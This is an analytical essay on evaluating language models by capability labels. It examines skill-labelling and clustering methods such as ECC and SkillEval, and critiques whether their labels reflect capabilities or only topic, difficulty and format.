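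Each search returned 20 prompts per skill, and GPT-4o judged whether the skill was relevant to each one. On MMTBench, the share of relevant prompts was between 18 and 45.5 percentage points higher with skill labels than with the other methods. When the search covered all the benchmarks except MMBench, the advantage over embeddings was between 32.5 and 50.75 points. This larger search did not include attributes, partly because of the cost. Attributes did better than embeddings on MMTBench, so embeddings fall short partly because they lack a written description. The further gain from skill labels over attributes suggests that the labels hold information about how to solve the prompt.

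However, GPT-4o both wrote the labels and judged the search results. If it had labelled a prompt "spatial reasoning", it would probably accept that prompt as a match for the same phrase later, even if a person would not. The search also favoured skill labels because the query was the name of a skill. A description such as "photograph of a street" could belong to a prompt that requires judging distance and still have an embedding far from that of "judging distance". The experiment therefore shows that the labels help someone search for prompts by skill, but it is weaker evidence that they sort prompts by what a solver must do.

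A second test used models' scores instead of a judge of relevance. Moayeri and colleagues split every slice into prompts from MMLU-Pro, which contains only text, and prompts from the image benchmarks. They then measured how closely a model's accuracy on the two sets was correlated across slices. The correlation was at least 0.79, out of a maximum of 1, for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so each model tended to do better on the image prompts in slices where it did better on the text prompts. They take this to suggest that skills reflect something deeper than surface attributes such as whether a prompt has an image.

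The presence of an image is only one surface attribute, though, and topic is another. A model that knows little law will do badly on both legal text and images of legal documents, so slices named after subjects could also produce a high correlation. Differences in difficulty could have the same effect. If counting is hard for every model, with or without images, each model will have low scores on both kinds of counting prompt, which will raise its correlation without revealing anything particular to that model.

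Routing avoids the second objection because it depends on differences between models. A router sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it correctly. For each prompt, Moayeri and colleagues averaged each of the three models' accuracy on the slices containing the prompt, leaving out the prompt itself and weighting smaller slices more heavily, then chose the model with the highest average. On MMLU-Pro, this raised accuracy to 62.9%, from 59.5% for Gemini, the best of the three there. Across all twelve benchmarks, the gain was about 3 points.

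They didn't compare this with routing by topic, but the accuracies they report for each benchmark allow a crude comparison. Weighted by the number of prompts, the best single model gets about 68.1% and the skill-based router about 71.0%. Picking the best model for each benchmark, without using any labels, would get about 69.6%. This rule benefits from hindsight because it uses the results to choose the models, but it achieves about half of the gain using only the source of each prompt. It can't explain the gain within MMLU-Pro. A rule based on subject might do well there, because the benchmark has 14 subject categories and the three models differed most by subject. Gemini, for example, was strong in mathematics and science and weak in law.

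Many of the labels with the largest differences name those subjects outright. "Applying constitutional law" probably covers much the same prompts as a "constitutional law" tag would, so Gemini's low score under it adds little to a score by subject. "Traffic signal identification", on which GPT-4o was 16.7% more accurate than the others on average, is similarly ambiguous, because the gap could concern street scenes, small coloured objects, or identifying something in a picture.

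### Grouping prompts by which models answer them well

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if two prompts require the same capability, the same models should tend to do well on both, whatever the prompts are about. Their method, Evidence-Calibrated Clustering (ECC), groups prompts using both their text and models' results on them, so it can show how far groups based on text agree with groups based on performance.

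The results take the form of comparisons. A judge, usually another language model, has scored several models' answers to a prompt, and any two models with different scores count as a win for one and a loss for the other. ECC turns these wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that dates from 1952 and that Chatbot Arena also uses. It gives each language model *i* a strength θ(*i*), and the probability that *j* beats *i* is

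1 / (1 + e^−(θ(*j*) − θ(*i*))).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 1 in strength gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

An ordinary ranking has one strength for each language model. ECC has one for each language model in each cluster, so that a model can be strong in one cluster and weak in another. Each cluster also has a centre among the embeddings. How badly prompt *q* fits cluster *k* is then a single number,

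loss(*q*, *k*) = comparison loss(*q*, *k*) − λ × similarity(*q*, *k*).

The comparison loss is the average of −log *p* over the results seen on the prompt, where *p* is the probability of each result under the cluster's strengths. It is small when the cluster predicts those results well. The similarity is measured between the prompt's embedding and the cluster's centre, and λ sets how much the text counts. Wu and colleagues normally set λ to 3.

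In the opening example, model A solved the hydrocarbon prompt and model B didn't. Suppose that one cluster contains mostly chemistry and has a similarity of 0.8 to this prompt, but B leads A by 2 in it. Another cluster has a similarity of only 0.6, but A leads B by 2. A's win had a probability of 12% in the chemistry cluster, so the loss there is 2.13 − 2.4 = −0.27. In the other cluster, A's win had a probability of 88%, so the loss is 0.13 − 1.8 = −1.67. A lower loss means a better fit, so the hydrocarbon prompt goes into the second cluster, even though it is more similar to the chemistry cluster. A also solved the contract prompt and B failed it, which would favour the second cluster for that prompt too.

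ECC divides each prompt among the clusters, with weights proportional to e^(−loss/*T*), where *T* is normally 0.1. If two clusters' losses differ by 0.1, the one with the lower loss gets 73% of the prompt and the other gets 27%. In the hydrocarbon example the losses differ by 1.4, so practically all the weight goes to one cluster. Dividing prompts should suit those that need several capabilities, but it therefore matters only when clusters fit almost equally well. The procedure starts with random weights, uses them to compute each cluster's centre and strengths, recomputes the weights, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. With 30 clusters, this took at most 32 rounds.

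Wu and colleagues tested ECC on three public collections of prompts with answers from 11 to 16 models. They normally formed the clusters from 80% of the prompts, using seven comparisons for each prompt, and predicted comparisons on the remaining 20%. They measured success as the percentage drop in comparison loss relative to using one ranking for all prompts.

The makers of MMLU (57 subjects), MMLU-Pro and MATH (seven problem types) sorted every prompt by subject or problem type. With as many clusters as each benchmark had categories, ECC improved on a single ranking by an average of 17.64 percentage points more than the human categories did. The human categories barely improved on a single ranking, and on MMLU they made the predictions worse.

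Wu and colleagues also built text-based clusters from embeddings alone and performance-based clusters from comparisons alone, and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two agreed. The index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of prompts belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The text-based and performance-based clusters scored 0.021 against each other. ECC's clusters, which use both kinds of information, scored 0.108 against the text-based clusters and 0.187 against the performance-based ones.

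The index of 0.021 suggests that grouping similar texts is a poor way to find capabilities, though some of the disagreement may be noise. Each prompt was placed in one of 20 clusters using only seven comparisons, and a second set of seven might place it in a different one. Measuring the overlap between two performance-based clusterings, each built from different comparisons, would show how high the index could reasonably go. If those two scored only 0.2, a score of 0.021 with the text-based clusters would be much weaker evidence that grouping by text fails to find capabilities.

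### One extra comparison

The 17.64-point gain also depends on information that the human categories didn't get. For each new prompt, ECC normally sees the result of one comparison between two randomly chosen models, which Wu and colleagues call a probe, before it predicts the rest. With the human categories, they used only the ranking for the prompt's subject. They gave the probe to the embedding-based clusters, and they also reported results without it. All the figures below are gains over a single ranking, in percent.

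| Clusters formed from | New prompt placed by | SPROUT | RouterBench | Open LLM Leaderboard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 10.45 | 6.84 | 0.66 |
| Text and comparisons (ECC) | Text | 11.55 | 8.25 | 1.25 |
| Text | Text and one comparison | 13.98 | 8.39 | 1.82 |
| Comparisons | Text and one comparison | 25.01 | 28.31 | 20.96 |
| Text and comparisons (ECC) | Text and one comparison | 26.15 | 31.05 | 21.04 |

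ECC beats the text-based clusters by 18 points on average with a probe, but by only about one point from text alone. A labelling model normally has only the text, because it reads a prompt before any model has answered it. The table suggests that performance-based groups exist but that an embedding of the prompt predicts them poorly. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a system that Wu and colleagues trained to predict rankings directly from the text, did worse than a single ranking on two of the three collections. Neither result rules out that a labelling model could do better if it solved the prompt first. That remains untested, because Wu and colleagues didn't include clusters of written capability labels in their comparison.

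It is also unclear how much of the gain from the probe reflects capability. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and model A beats model B on a prompt. Then A was right and B was wrong, so on that prompt A can't lose to any other model and B can't beat one. When ties are left out, as they normally were, the probe already determines the result of every other comparison involving A or B. ECC can use this by moving the prompt to a cluster where A is strong and B is weak, which improves its predictions even if A was right by luck.

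Another experiment partly addresses this. Wu and colleagues formed clusters without any answers from one model, so luck in that model's answers can't have shaped them. They then used up to 100 comparisons to estimate the model's strength in each cluster. With 100 comparisons, ECC's gain was 16.3 points larger than that of the text-based clusters. When used for routing with a probe, ECC also improved the quality of the chosen answers by an average of 16.6% over text-based clusters.

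Still, the clusters could be useful for a new model because they reflect something other than capability, such as difficulty. On very hard multiple-choice prompts, most correct answers are lucky guesses, so weak models beat strong ones nearly as often as they lose to them. On easy prompts, almost all the models that fail are weak. A method that groups prompts by results would therefore separate hard prompts from easy ones even if both needed the same capability, and a new model's results would fit the same pattern. Answer format could have a similar effect if some models often write a paragraph where the scorer expects a single letter. So could a judge that scores long answers higher, since it would favour some models only on open-ended prompts.

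Wu and colleagues checked whether the gain depended on one judge. MMLU-Pro appears in two of their collections, which score answers differently, and ECC's gain with 30 clusters was 22.0% in one and 19.6% in the other. The text-based clusters gained 3.4% and 1.6%. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on one way of scoring, though each judge's preferences could still have shaped the clusters formed from its own scores. ECC also kept its advantage when the subject matter changed. Its clusters formed on MMLU-Pro gave a gain of 20.8% on the mathematics problems in MATH, against 2.5% for text-based clusters. That makes it unlikely that ECC merely rediscovers topics, but difficulty and format would also carry over from one benchmark to another. GPT-5.2 summarized some of the clusters, but it worked from the text of the prompts, so its summaries can't settle whether the clusters capture capability.

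An evaluator could separate these explanations by comparing prompts of equal difficulty and the same format within each cluster. If the same models still did well on prompts about different subjects, a shared capability would be the most plausible remaining explanation.

### What the labels add to subject scores

SkillEval depends on written labels, whereas ECC forms its clusters without them. Arda and colleagues tested how much SkillEval's estimates add to scores that don't require labels. To predict whether a model will answer a new prompt correctly, SkillEval uses the model's estimated levels on only the capabilities assigned to that prompt, and a difficulty it infers from the prompt's text. The study covered 3,811 models and held out a fifth of the prompts for testing.

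A model's estimated levels correlated at 0.73 on average with its accuracy on the test prompts for each capability. When SkillEval chose a model for each test prompt, the chosen model was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model. A router that picked the model with the best results on the ten training prompts most similar in text reached 62.1%. SkillEval's lead over this router suggests that the labels capture more than similar wording, although ten prompts are too few to rank thousands of models well.

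Other results suggest that the capabilities add rather little to predictions about individual prompts. IRTNet, which describes each model by hundreds of unnamed abilities, predicted answers to unseen prompts better than SkillEval did, with an AUC of about 0.75 against 0.72. The named capabilities are therefore easier to read but somewhat less accurate. Arda and colleagues also tested SkillEval on 200 new models. With no answers from these models, it used the same average profile for all of them and reached an AUC of 0.682 within each model. With all 7,618 available answers from each, the AUC rose only to 0.693. Almost all of SkillEval's ability to predict which prompts a model would get right came from how hard each prompt was for models in general.

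The answers did help with a coarser task, predicting a new model's benchmark scores, where they cut the average error from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2. SkillEval also predicted scores within each benchmark better than IRTNet did. For instance, its predictions for IFEval correlated with the true scores at 0.966, against 0.718 for IRTNet. One would expect this pattern if the profiles mostly recorded how good each model is at each benchmark.

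Arda and colleagues examined that possibility with partial correlations. A partial correlation measures whether two quantities still go together once a third has explained what it can. Here the two quantities are a model's estimated level on a capability and its accuracy on test prompts for that capability, and the third could be the model's overall accuracy. Strong models tend to have high values of both, so the two would correlate even if the label were meaningless. The partial correlation asks whether a model with a higher estimate than others of the same overall strength also does better than they do on that capability's prompts. For quantities *x* and *y* and a third quantity *z*, it is

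(*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) *r*(*yz*)) / √((1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²)),

where each *r* is an ordinary correlation. To take invented figures, suppose the estimate and the test accuracy correlate at 0.8, but overall accuracy correlates at 0.9 with the estimate and at 0.8 with the test accuracy. The partial correlation is then only 0.31.

They computed this across models for each of the 41 capabilities with at least ten test prompts, then averaged the results. As a placebo, they shuffled which test prompts belonged to which capability. Prompts could move only within their own benchmark, so each placebo group had the same size and mix of benchmarks as the real one.

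| Removed from both quantities | Average partial correlation | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

Removing overall accuracy left 0.35, so the estimates reflect more than a model's general strength. But the placebo, which used false slices, still produced 0.22. If a capability's prompts come mostly from MATH, its estimate partly measures how good a model is at MATH, which helps predict the model's accuracy on any handful of MATH prompts. Much of the 0.35 can therefore be explained by how well a model does on the benchmark as a whole, without any more specific capability.

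Removing the five benchmark accuracies rules out that explanation. The placebo correlation falls to about zero, as expected, but the real slices still have a correlation of 0.135. This is the best evidence in the study that the labels pick out real differences within a benchmark, though the effect is small and accounts for less than 2% of the remaining variation.

The subtasks are the benchmark makers' own divisions. After controlling for accuracy on all 38 of them, 0.021 remains, which is close to zero. A model's estimated capabilities therefore add almost no information to its subtask scores. Arda and colleagues accept that their results don't separate the estimates from subtask accuracy. Their procedure may have encouraged this overlap by giving the labelling model the name of each prompt's subtask.

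The labels may capture more than topic, because some subtasks are closer to capabilities. In BBH's "web of lies", the solver has to work out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements about who lies, and the people and their lives are irrelevant. Removing accuracy on that subtask therefore removes a kind of reasoning along with the setting. Small slices also add noise, which pulls every correlation towards zero. A model that would get half of all such prompts right could easily get three or seven out of ten. But the noise was the same when removing the benchmark accuracies left a correlation of 0.135, so it can't explain the drop from there to 0.021. For these five benchmarks, the labels mostly recovered distinctions that people had already made, some by topic and some by capability.

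### Moving to a benchmark the system has not seen

If a label captures a capability and not only a topic, estimates of that capability should help predict a model's performance on other topics. For example, an estimate from logic puzzles of how well a model tracks several conditions should help predict how well it handles conditions in a writing task. Arda and colleagues tested this by training SkillEval only on MATH, BBH and GPQA, then using it to choose models for prompts from IFEval and MuSR. MuSR contains long reasoning puzzles, such as identifying a suspect from alibis and motives.

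| Share of prompts that the chosen model answered correctly | MuSR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Strongest single model | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| SkillEval, trained on the other three benchmarks | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| SkillEval, trained on all five (separate test prompts) | 54.4% | 82.0% |

On MuSR, the estimates still let SkillEval choose better than chance, but it only equalled the strongest single model. The difference between 47.0% and 46.7% is about two prompts out of 756. MuSR was also a fairly easy benchmark to transfer to, because 82% of the capabilities assigned to its prompts also occur in BBH, which has many multi-step puzzles too.

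On IFEval, SkillEval did slightly worse than a random choice and 32 points worse than the strongest model. Some of the capabilities that IFEval needs had no training prompts in the other three benchmarks, so the system had no results for estimating them. But only 23% of IFEval's prompts need these capabilities, so Arda and colleagues conclude that missing capabilities don't fully explain the failure. They advise users to include the target kind of benchmark in the system's training.

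"At least some" can mean very few. Since nearly all the prompts under "Word Count Constraints" come from IFEval, at most four were left to train on, too few to estimate a model's level even if the label named a real capability. The failure on IFEval is therefore partly due to a shortage of data, which is another effect of the confounding of topic and capability. A fairer test would need several benchmarks that each contain many prompts with word limits, on different subjects and in different formats, much as Chi and colleagues used the same objects in problems governed by different laws.

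## Do published labels fit the prompts beneath them?

Checking whether a label's wording fits requires reading the prompts under it. Wu and colleagues and Arda and colleagues both printed some of their prompts along with the labels. The criticisms below come from comparing those prompts with their labels, and neither team makes them.

### How GPT-5.2 described four groups of prompts

Wu and colleagues wanted to see why performance data separated prompts that looked alike. They compared 20 clusters from ECC, which uses both text and models' results, with 20 clusters formed from text alone. ECC's clusters 1 and 10 overlapped heavily with two of the text clusters, one about chemistry and biochemistry and the other about materials. Each of the two ECC clusters contained prompts on both subjects, so combining the two ways of dividing the prompts gave four groups to examine.

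GPT-5.2 received two groups of prompts at a time, labelled A and B, with a template to fill in. The template separates a group's topic, meaning its main surface theme, from its "hidden capabilities", defined as underlying skills, behaviour patterns or bottlenecks. GPT-5.2 had to describe each group independently before comparing them. It could name one to three capabilities per group, using as few as would explain most of the prompts. For each capability, it had to copy two snippets of at most twelve words from different prompts. The instructions also told it to treat both groups alike and to use no outside knowledge of the datasets.

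A separate space for the topic makes "chemistry" less likely to appear as a capability, and exact snippets let other people check the answer. But GPT-5.2 saw only the prompts, so any "bottleneck" it named was a guess.

Wu and colleagues compared four pairs of groups. In two pairs, the groups covered the same subject but ECC had separated them. In the other two, the groups covered different subjects but ECC had put them together. Each group was in two pairs, so GPT-5.2 described it twice.

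| Group | Capabilities named in the comparison within one subject | Capabilities named in the comparison within one ECC cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, cluster 1 | Mechanism-based causal reasoning; method-driven structure/property inference | Parameter-response reasoning; simulation-based property prediction |
| Chemistry, cluster 10 | Mechanism-based causal reasoning; constraint-aware molecular design; simulation/measurement protocol design | Selective intervention design; causal kinetics under parameter changes; analytical quantification planning |
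| Materials, cluster 1 | Variable-property sensitivity reasoning; physics-based computational prediction; synthesis route optimization planning | Parameter-response reasoning; synthesis/processing optimization; simulation-based property prediction |
| Materials, cluster 10 | Process parameter optimization reasoning; application-driven system design; experimental protocol articulation | Structure-property mapping; multi-objective process optimization; modeling/simulation method integration |

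### Capability, subject or phrasing?

GPT-5.2 gave the label "mechanism-based causal reasoning" to both chemistry groups. The label is probably accurate, since both groups contain requests to explain reaction mechanisms, but a capability that both need can't explain why ECC separated them.

GPT-5.2 also listed "method-driven structure/property inference" as shared, although it had named this capability only for cluster 1. This may not be an outright mistake, because the template allowed only three capabilities per group and cluster 10 already had three, one of them similar. But in the same answer, GPT-5.2 also described this kind of inference as distinguishing cluster 1. Across the four comparisons, GPT-5.2 listed ten shared capabilities, only three of which appear in both groups' own lists.

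GPT-5.2 then gave three differences in capability. The most convincing is that cluster 10 adds constraints to design tasks, such as attacking cancer cells "without harming healthy cells in the body". Designing something to meet conditions is a different task from explaining a reaction, and GPT-5.2 named this capability again, in different words, when it described the group a second time. But the phrasing may exaggerate what some prompts require. One prompt asks how to design a drug that targets the cell wall of certain bacteria but spares human cells. Human cells have no cell wall, so a solver could answer much of it by recalling that penicillin and related drugs stop bacteria from building theirs.

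GPT-5.2 also wrote that cluster 1 requires inferring properties from evidence while cluster 10 requires planning a procedure, but the snippets hardly support this distinction. One snippet for cluster 1 is "based on Density Functional Theory calculations", and one for cluster 10 begins "Using quantum chemistry calculations". Density functional theory is a standard method in quantum chemistry, so the two prompts involve much the same kind of work.

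The remaining difference, between therapies in cluster 10 and reaction mechanisms in cluster 1, is mostly a difference in topic. GPT-5.2 used the same snippet, about the bacterial cell wall, as evidence for both a difference in capability and a difference in topic.

The other snippet for inference from evidence comes from a prompt that asks the solver to identify an unknown compound with the formula C₁₀H₁₂O from its infrared and NMR spectra, but the printed prompt doesn't include the spectra. Many compounds have that formula, so a good answer would point out that the data are missing. The label repeats the method mentioned in the prompt, though nobody could apply it without the spectra. The physics student who filed two momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" made a similar mistake.

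GPT-5.2 also listed strict answer formats as a pattern in some of cluster 10's chemistry prompts, but did not include them among the capabilities. A model that doesn't follow format instructions could lose on those prompts even if it is good at chemistry, so format may be part of the reason ECC separated the groups.

### Names that would suit either cluster

Wu and colleagues conclude from the four comparisons that cluster 1 requires "parameter-to-outcome causal modeling" supported by simulation, and that cluster 10 requires optimisation under constraints. The table only partly supports this. Design or optimisation appears for cluster 10 in both subjects, but also for the materials prompts in cluster 1. Cluster 10 also has "causal kinetics under parameter changes" and "modeling/simulation method integration", which sound like descriptions of cluster 1.

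Some of the printed prompts are hard to tell apart. One in cluster 1 asks how a nanoparticle's size and shape affect its stability, and one in cluster 10 asks how the size of gold nanoparticles affects their stability in contact with a solvent molecule. Both call for molecular dynamics simulations. If the two prompts need different capabilities, the labels don't identify them. Seven comparisons may also have been too few to put both prompts in the right cluster.

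The evidence that ECC joins different subjects because they need the same capability has another weakness. The template requires GPT-5.2 to describe a capability that the two groups share and doesn't let it answer that there is none, so it described one for every pair. It wrote "Mechanistic, method-backed scientific reasoning" for the chemistry groups, which ECC separated, and "Parameter-response causal modeling" for the two groups in cluster 1, which ECC joined. These descriptions don't show which pair ECC had joined.

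The chemistry and materials prompts in cluster 1 are also more alike than their subject names suggest. Both sets include almost the same question about using Monte Carlo simulations to study how temperature affects the melting of ice, so ECC could have grouped the two subjects without detecting a hidden capability.

None of this affects ECC's clusters or predictions, which don't depend on the summaries. Wu and colleagues also published the template, the full outputs and example prompts, which made these criticisms possible. They describe all the summaries as human-verified but don't explain who verified them, how many people took part, whether those people knew which groups ECC had separated, or how often they corrected GPT-5.2. The instructions accompanying their code cover clustering, routing and ranking, but not the summaries. The kind of verification matters because a person can confirm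 in a few minutes that the snippets occur in the prompts, but needs much longer to confirm that a label describes most of a large group.

### How to test labels like these

Two snippets can show only that a label fits two prompts. Wu and colleagues report how many prompts each group contains, but not how many of them the label fits. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters words together with the text around them, prints 30 random members of each of twelve clusters and marks whether each one matches the cluster's theme. More than 90% matched in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% matched in only one. But samples of 30 give rough estimates. If 27 match, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

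If a label is supposed to explain what separates two groups of prompts, the evaluator also has to count how many prompts it fits in the other group. A label like "mechanism-based causal reasoning" that fits 80% of one chemistry group and 78% of the other doesn't explain the difference between them. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) builds this check into its method. GPT-3 reads samples from two collections of text and proposes ways in which they differ. A second model then judges whether each proposal is true of individual texts, and the method discards any proposal without a clear statistical difference between the collections. Many of GPT-3's proposals were no more often true of one collection than of the other.

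Even a real difference in counts may mean little, because any two groups of prompts differ somewhat by chance, and a language model asked for differences will look for them. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) shows how chance differences can mislead when comparing single words. It randomly labels 1,844 transcripts from the Irish parliament A or B, so the two groups have no systematic difference. A common statistical test still finds far more words "typical" of A or B than it should. A debate about fishing uses the word "fishing" many times, so the word appears typical of whichever group contains that transcript. Prompts are shorter, but a few near-duplicates about gold nanoparticles in one group could have the same effect.

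The remedy is to run the same labelling procedure on meaningless groups. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, did this with 38,639 short biographies of Twitter users who had mentioned Donald Trump. They divided the biographies into ten clusters using several methods, and once at random. They asked 39 people to name the clusters and rate how coherent each cluster was, and had ChatGPT name the clusters 39 times. Both the people and ChatGPT could answer "None" if they saw no common thread.

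People rated the most frequent words in each cluster as fitting together well, even when the clusters were random. ChatGPT also named the random clusters fairly consistently, probably because the whole collection involved politics and "political" was a reasonable name for any part of it. Only the comparison with random clusters showed which methods had found meaningful groups. Similarly, the four groups in Wu and colleagues' study all consist of advanced chemistry or materials questions, so the label "method-backed scientific reasoning" would probably suit a random handful of those questions.

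An evaluator could pool all the prompts from the chemistry groups, shuffle them, and divide them into two new groups of the original sizes. GPT-5.2 would then fill in the same template for the new groups. If the completed template still described one group as one that "foregrounds" design and the other as one that foregrounds analysis, with two good snippets for each, GPT-5.2's description of the real groups would be weak evidence that they differ.

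Repeating this many times gives a measure of how unusual the real result is. After each run, a second model or a person marks which prompts each label fits, and the evaluator records the largest difference in coverage between the two groups. If *n* is the number of random splits and *b* is the number whose difference is at least as large as the real one, then

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *n*).

Suppose the best label for the real groups fits 60% of the prompts in one and 15% in the other, a difference of 45 points, and that 2 of 99 random splits produce a label with at least as large a difference. Then *p* is 3/100, so a meaningless split would rarely produce such a good label. GPT-5.2 writes new labels for every split because it chose the original ones to suit the real groups, and reusing them would bias the comparison against the shuffled groups.

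The same difficulty arises in explaining what happens inside AI models, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of test for those explanations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that automatically written explanations often scored about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones.

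A label that passes the random-split test might still describe a subject rather than a capability. If cluster 10 has more prompts about drugs, "constraint-aware molecular design" will fit the real split better than every random one, even if constraints have nothing to do with the grouping. The evaluator could guard against this by shuffling prompts only within narrow subjects, so that each random group has as many prompts about drugs as the real one. Arda and colleagues took the same precaution with their placebo, shuffling prompts only within benchmarks.

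Another check is to give readers who don't know the grouping a label and a shuffled list of prompts, and ask them which prompts need that capability. The evaluator would then check whether their choices fell mostly in the right group. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) automates a similar check by giving a cluster's name to a second language model, which has to infer which texts belong to the cluster. Words such as "molecular" should be removed from the label first because they would reveal the subject. A harder test would ask readers to apply "design under constraints", a label from the chemistry prompts, to the materials prompts. If it also separated cluster 1 from cluster 10 among the materials prompts, the case that it names a capability would be much stronger.

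### The "Quadratic Formula" cluster

One of SkillEval's 100 capabilities is called "Quadratic Formula" and covers 451 prompts. Arda and colleagues print two of them as representative examples. The quadratic formula solves any equation of the form *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0, where *a* is not zero, by giving

*x* = (−*b* ± √(*b*² − 4*ac*)) / 2*a*.

The first example is to find the domain of √(√(*x*² − 16) − 3), the values of *x* that make it a real number. The quantity under the outer root can't be negative, so √(*x*² − 16) must be at least 3. Squaring both sides gives *x*² − 16 ≥ 9, or *x*² ≥ 25. The domain is therefore *x* ≤ −5 or *x* ≥ 5, which also keeps the inner root real. A solver could apply the quadratic formula to *x*² − 25 = 0 but doesn't need to, because taking the square root of 25 is enough.

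In the second example, *a* lies between −6 and −2, *b* lies between 3 and 5, and the solver must find the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a*. This equals 1 + *b*/*a*, and since *b*/*a* is negative, it is greatest when *b*/*a* is closest to zero, at *b* = 3 and *a* = −6. The answer is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the problem contains no quadratic equation.

So neither example needs the formula. "Working with inequalities" would be a better name for what they share. Two prompts out of 451 are too few to show how many of the others need it. If 80% did, two prompts drawn at random would both be exceptions only 4% of the time, but Arda and colleagues don't say they chose these two at random. They also write that the cluster's 20 prompts from GPQA, the science benchmark, require "algebraic manipulation", which suggests that the cluster is broader than its label.

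The way SkillEval forms its clusters makes this kind of mismatch likely. The paper doesn't print the phrases GPT-4o mini wrote for these prompts, but one for the first example might have been "solving quadratic inequalities to determine function domains". That phrase would be close to others about quadratic equations, and some of those would be close to phrases about the formula.

The phrases are divided into only 100 clusters, which hold about 133 phrases each on average. The algorithm joins clusters by the average distance between their phrases, so two phrases can end up together without being especially similar. Because one phrase is enough to place a prompt in a cluster, the second example could have been included because of a phrase about algebraic expressions, even if its other phrases described it better and were placed in other clusters.

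Naming the cluster is the last step, and Arda and colleagues don't explain how they chose the name. It probably isn't one of the original phrases, because the instructions required five to ten words and "Quadratic Formula" has two. The person or program that chose it may have looked at phrases from the middle of the cluster, which could well have the formula in common. The name would then be wrong for prompts at the edge.

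*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) reports a related problem with research papers. Labels based on the titles of highly cited papers can be unreliable because those papers are often unlike the rest of their cluster. Key terms that distinguish the cluster work better. The paper also notes that researchers mostly rely on informal know-how to label clusters this way. Moayeri and colleagues could safely name a merged cluster after its most central label because they merged only nearly identical labels. In a cluster as broad as SkillEval's, the central phrase may describe only a minority of the prompts.

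The other examples that Arda and colleagues print suggest that "Quadratic Formula" isn't an isolated case.

| Cluster name | Example prompt | Does the name fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of Nested Statements | Work out whether Kandi tells the truth from a chain of claims about who lies | Yes |
| Truthfulness of Nested Statements | A causal judgement question in which someone tells Billy not to come in the next morning | Apparently not, since the task is to judge what caused an outcome |
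| Structural Isomers in Organic Compounds | Identify a reaction product from its NMR spectrum | Doubtful, since the two answers shown contain different numbers of hydrogen atoms and so are not isomers of each other |
| Word Count Constraints | Write a post in lowercase that includes the word "story" at least twice | Loosely, since the limit is on one word and not on length |

These names are easy to understand, which may be why the mismatches are easy to miss. Arda and colleagues had a language model rate the clarity of their 100 skills, and the average was 4.07, compared with 4.14 for the Common Core, a set of US school mathematics standards written by experts. The model rated the description of each skill, not the prompts assigned to it, so a clear name like "Quadratic Formula" can rate highly whether or not its prompts fit.

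Arda and colleagues checked assignments separately, and their annotators accepted about 84% of those they saw. But the annotators read "revised descriptive skill names", so they might have accepted a prompt under a revised name and rejected it under the label "Quadratic Formula".

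## Would another run, prompt or model give the same labels?

The "Quadratic Formula" cluster came from one run of GPT-4o mini, with one set of instructions and one clustering. A second run might have given the same 451 prompts a better name, or spread them over several clusters. How much that matters depends on what the evaluator needs to stay the same: the wording of the labels, the groups of prompts, the scores computed from those groups, or the conclusions people draw from the scores.

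### Four kinds of stability

In the opening example, model B fails only the hydrocarbon and contract prompts. Suppose an evaluator labels the six prompts three times.

| | Name of the group with the hydrocarbon prompt | Prompts in that group | B's score on the group | B's score on "recalling a single fact" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Multi-step deduction | Hydrocarbon, contract | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
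| Run 2 | Answering questions about a described situation | Hydrocarbon, contract | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Run 3 | Multi-step deduction | Hydrocarbon | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

Runs 1 and 2 have identical groups and scores and differ only in the wording of the label, but that wording can change what a developer concludes. A developer who read the first label might train the model on reasoning problems, while one who read the second might check how it handles long questions.

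Run 3 has the same names as run 1, so comparing only the names would not show that the contract prompt has moved to the recall group. The move lowers B's recall score from 100% to 67%, although deduction is still its weakest capability.

### How much the wording changes

Arda and colleagues measured the word overlap between labels with the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the total number of distinct words. For example, the labels "deriving empirical formula from combustion data" and "deriving empirical formula from product masses" share four words and contain eight distinct words in total, so their index is 4/8, or 0.5.

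The index ignores meaning and word order. "Predicting products from reactants" and "predicting reactants from products" score 1, although working backwards from a product is a different skill. "Finding the simplest formula of a compound" means nearly the same as the first label above, but it scores 1/12, or about 0.08, because the two share only the word "formula".

Arda and colleagues tested how reference solutions affect the labels. The index was 0.73 between two runs given only the question, and 0.37 between labels written with the solution and labels written without it. If each set of labels had 20 distinct words, the two runs would share about 17 words, and the sets written with and without the solution would share about 11.

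Even an overlap of 0.73 is lower than one might expect. SkillEval's labelling model runs at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most probable next word. If the repeat runs also used temperature 0, they should have been almost identical. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) tests consistency at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 rather than 0, because agreement at 0 may only reflect the lack of randomness in sampling. SkillEval's overlap might well be lower at those higher temperatures.

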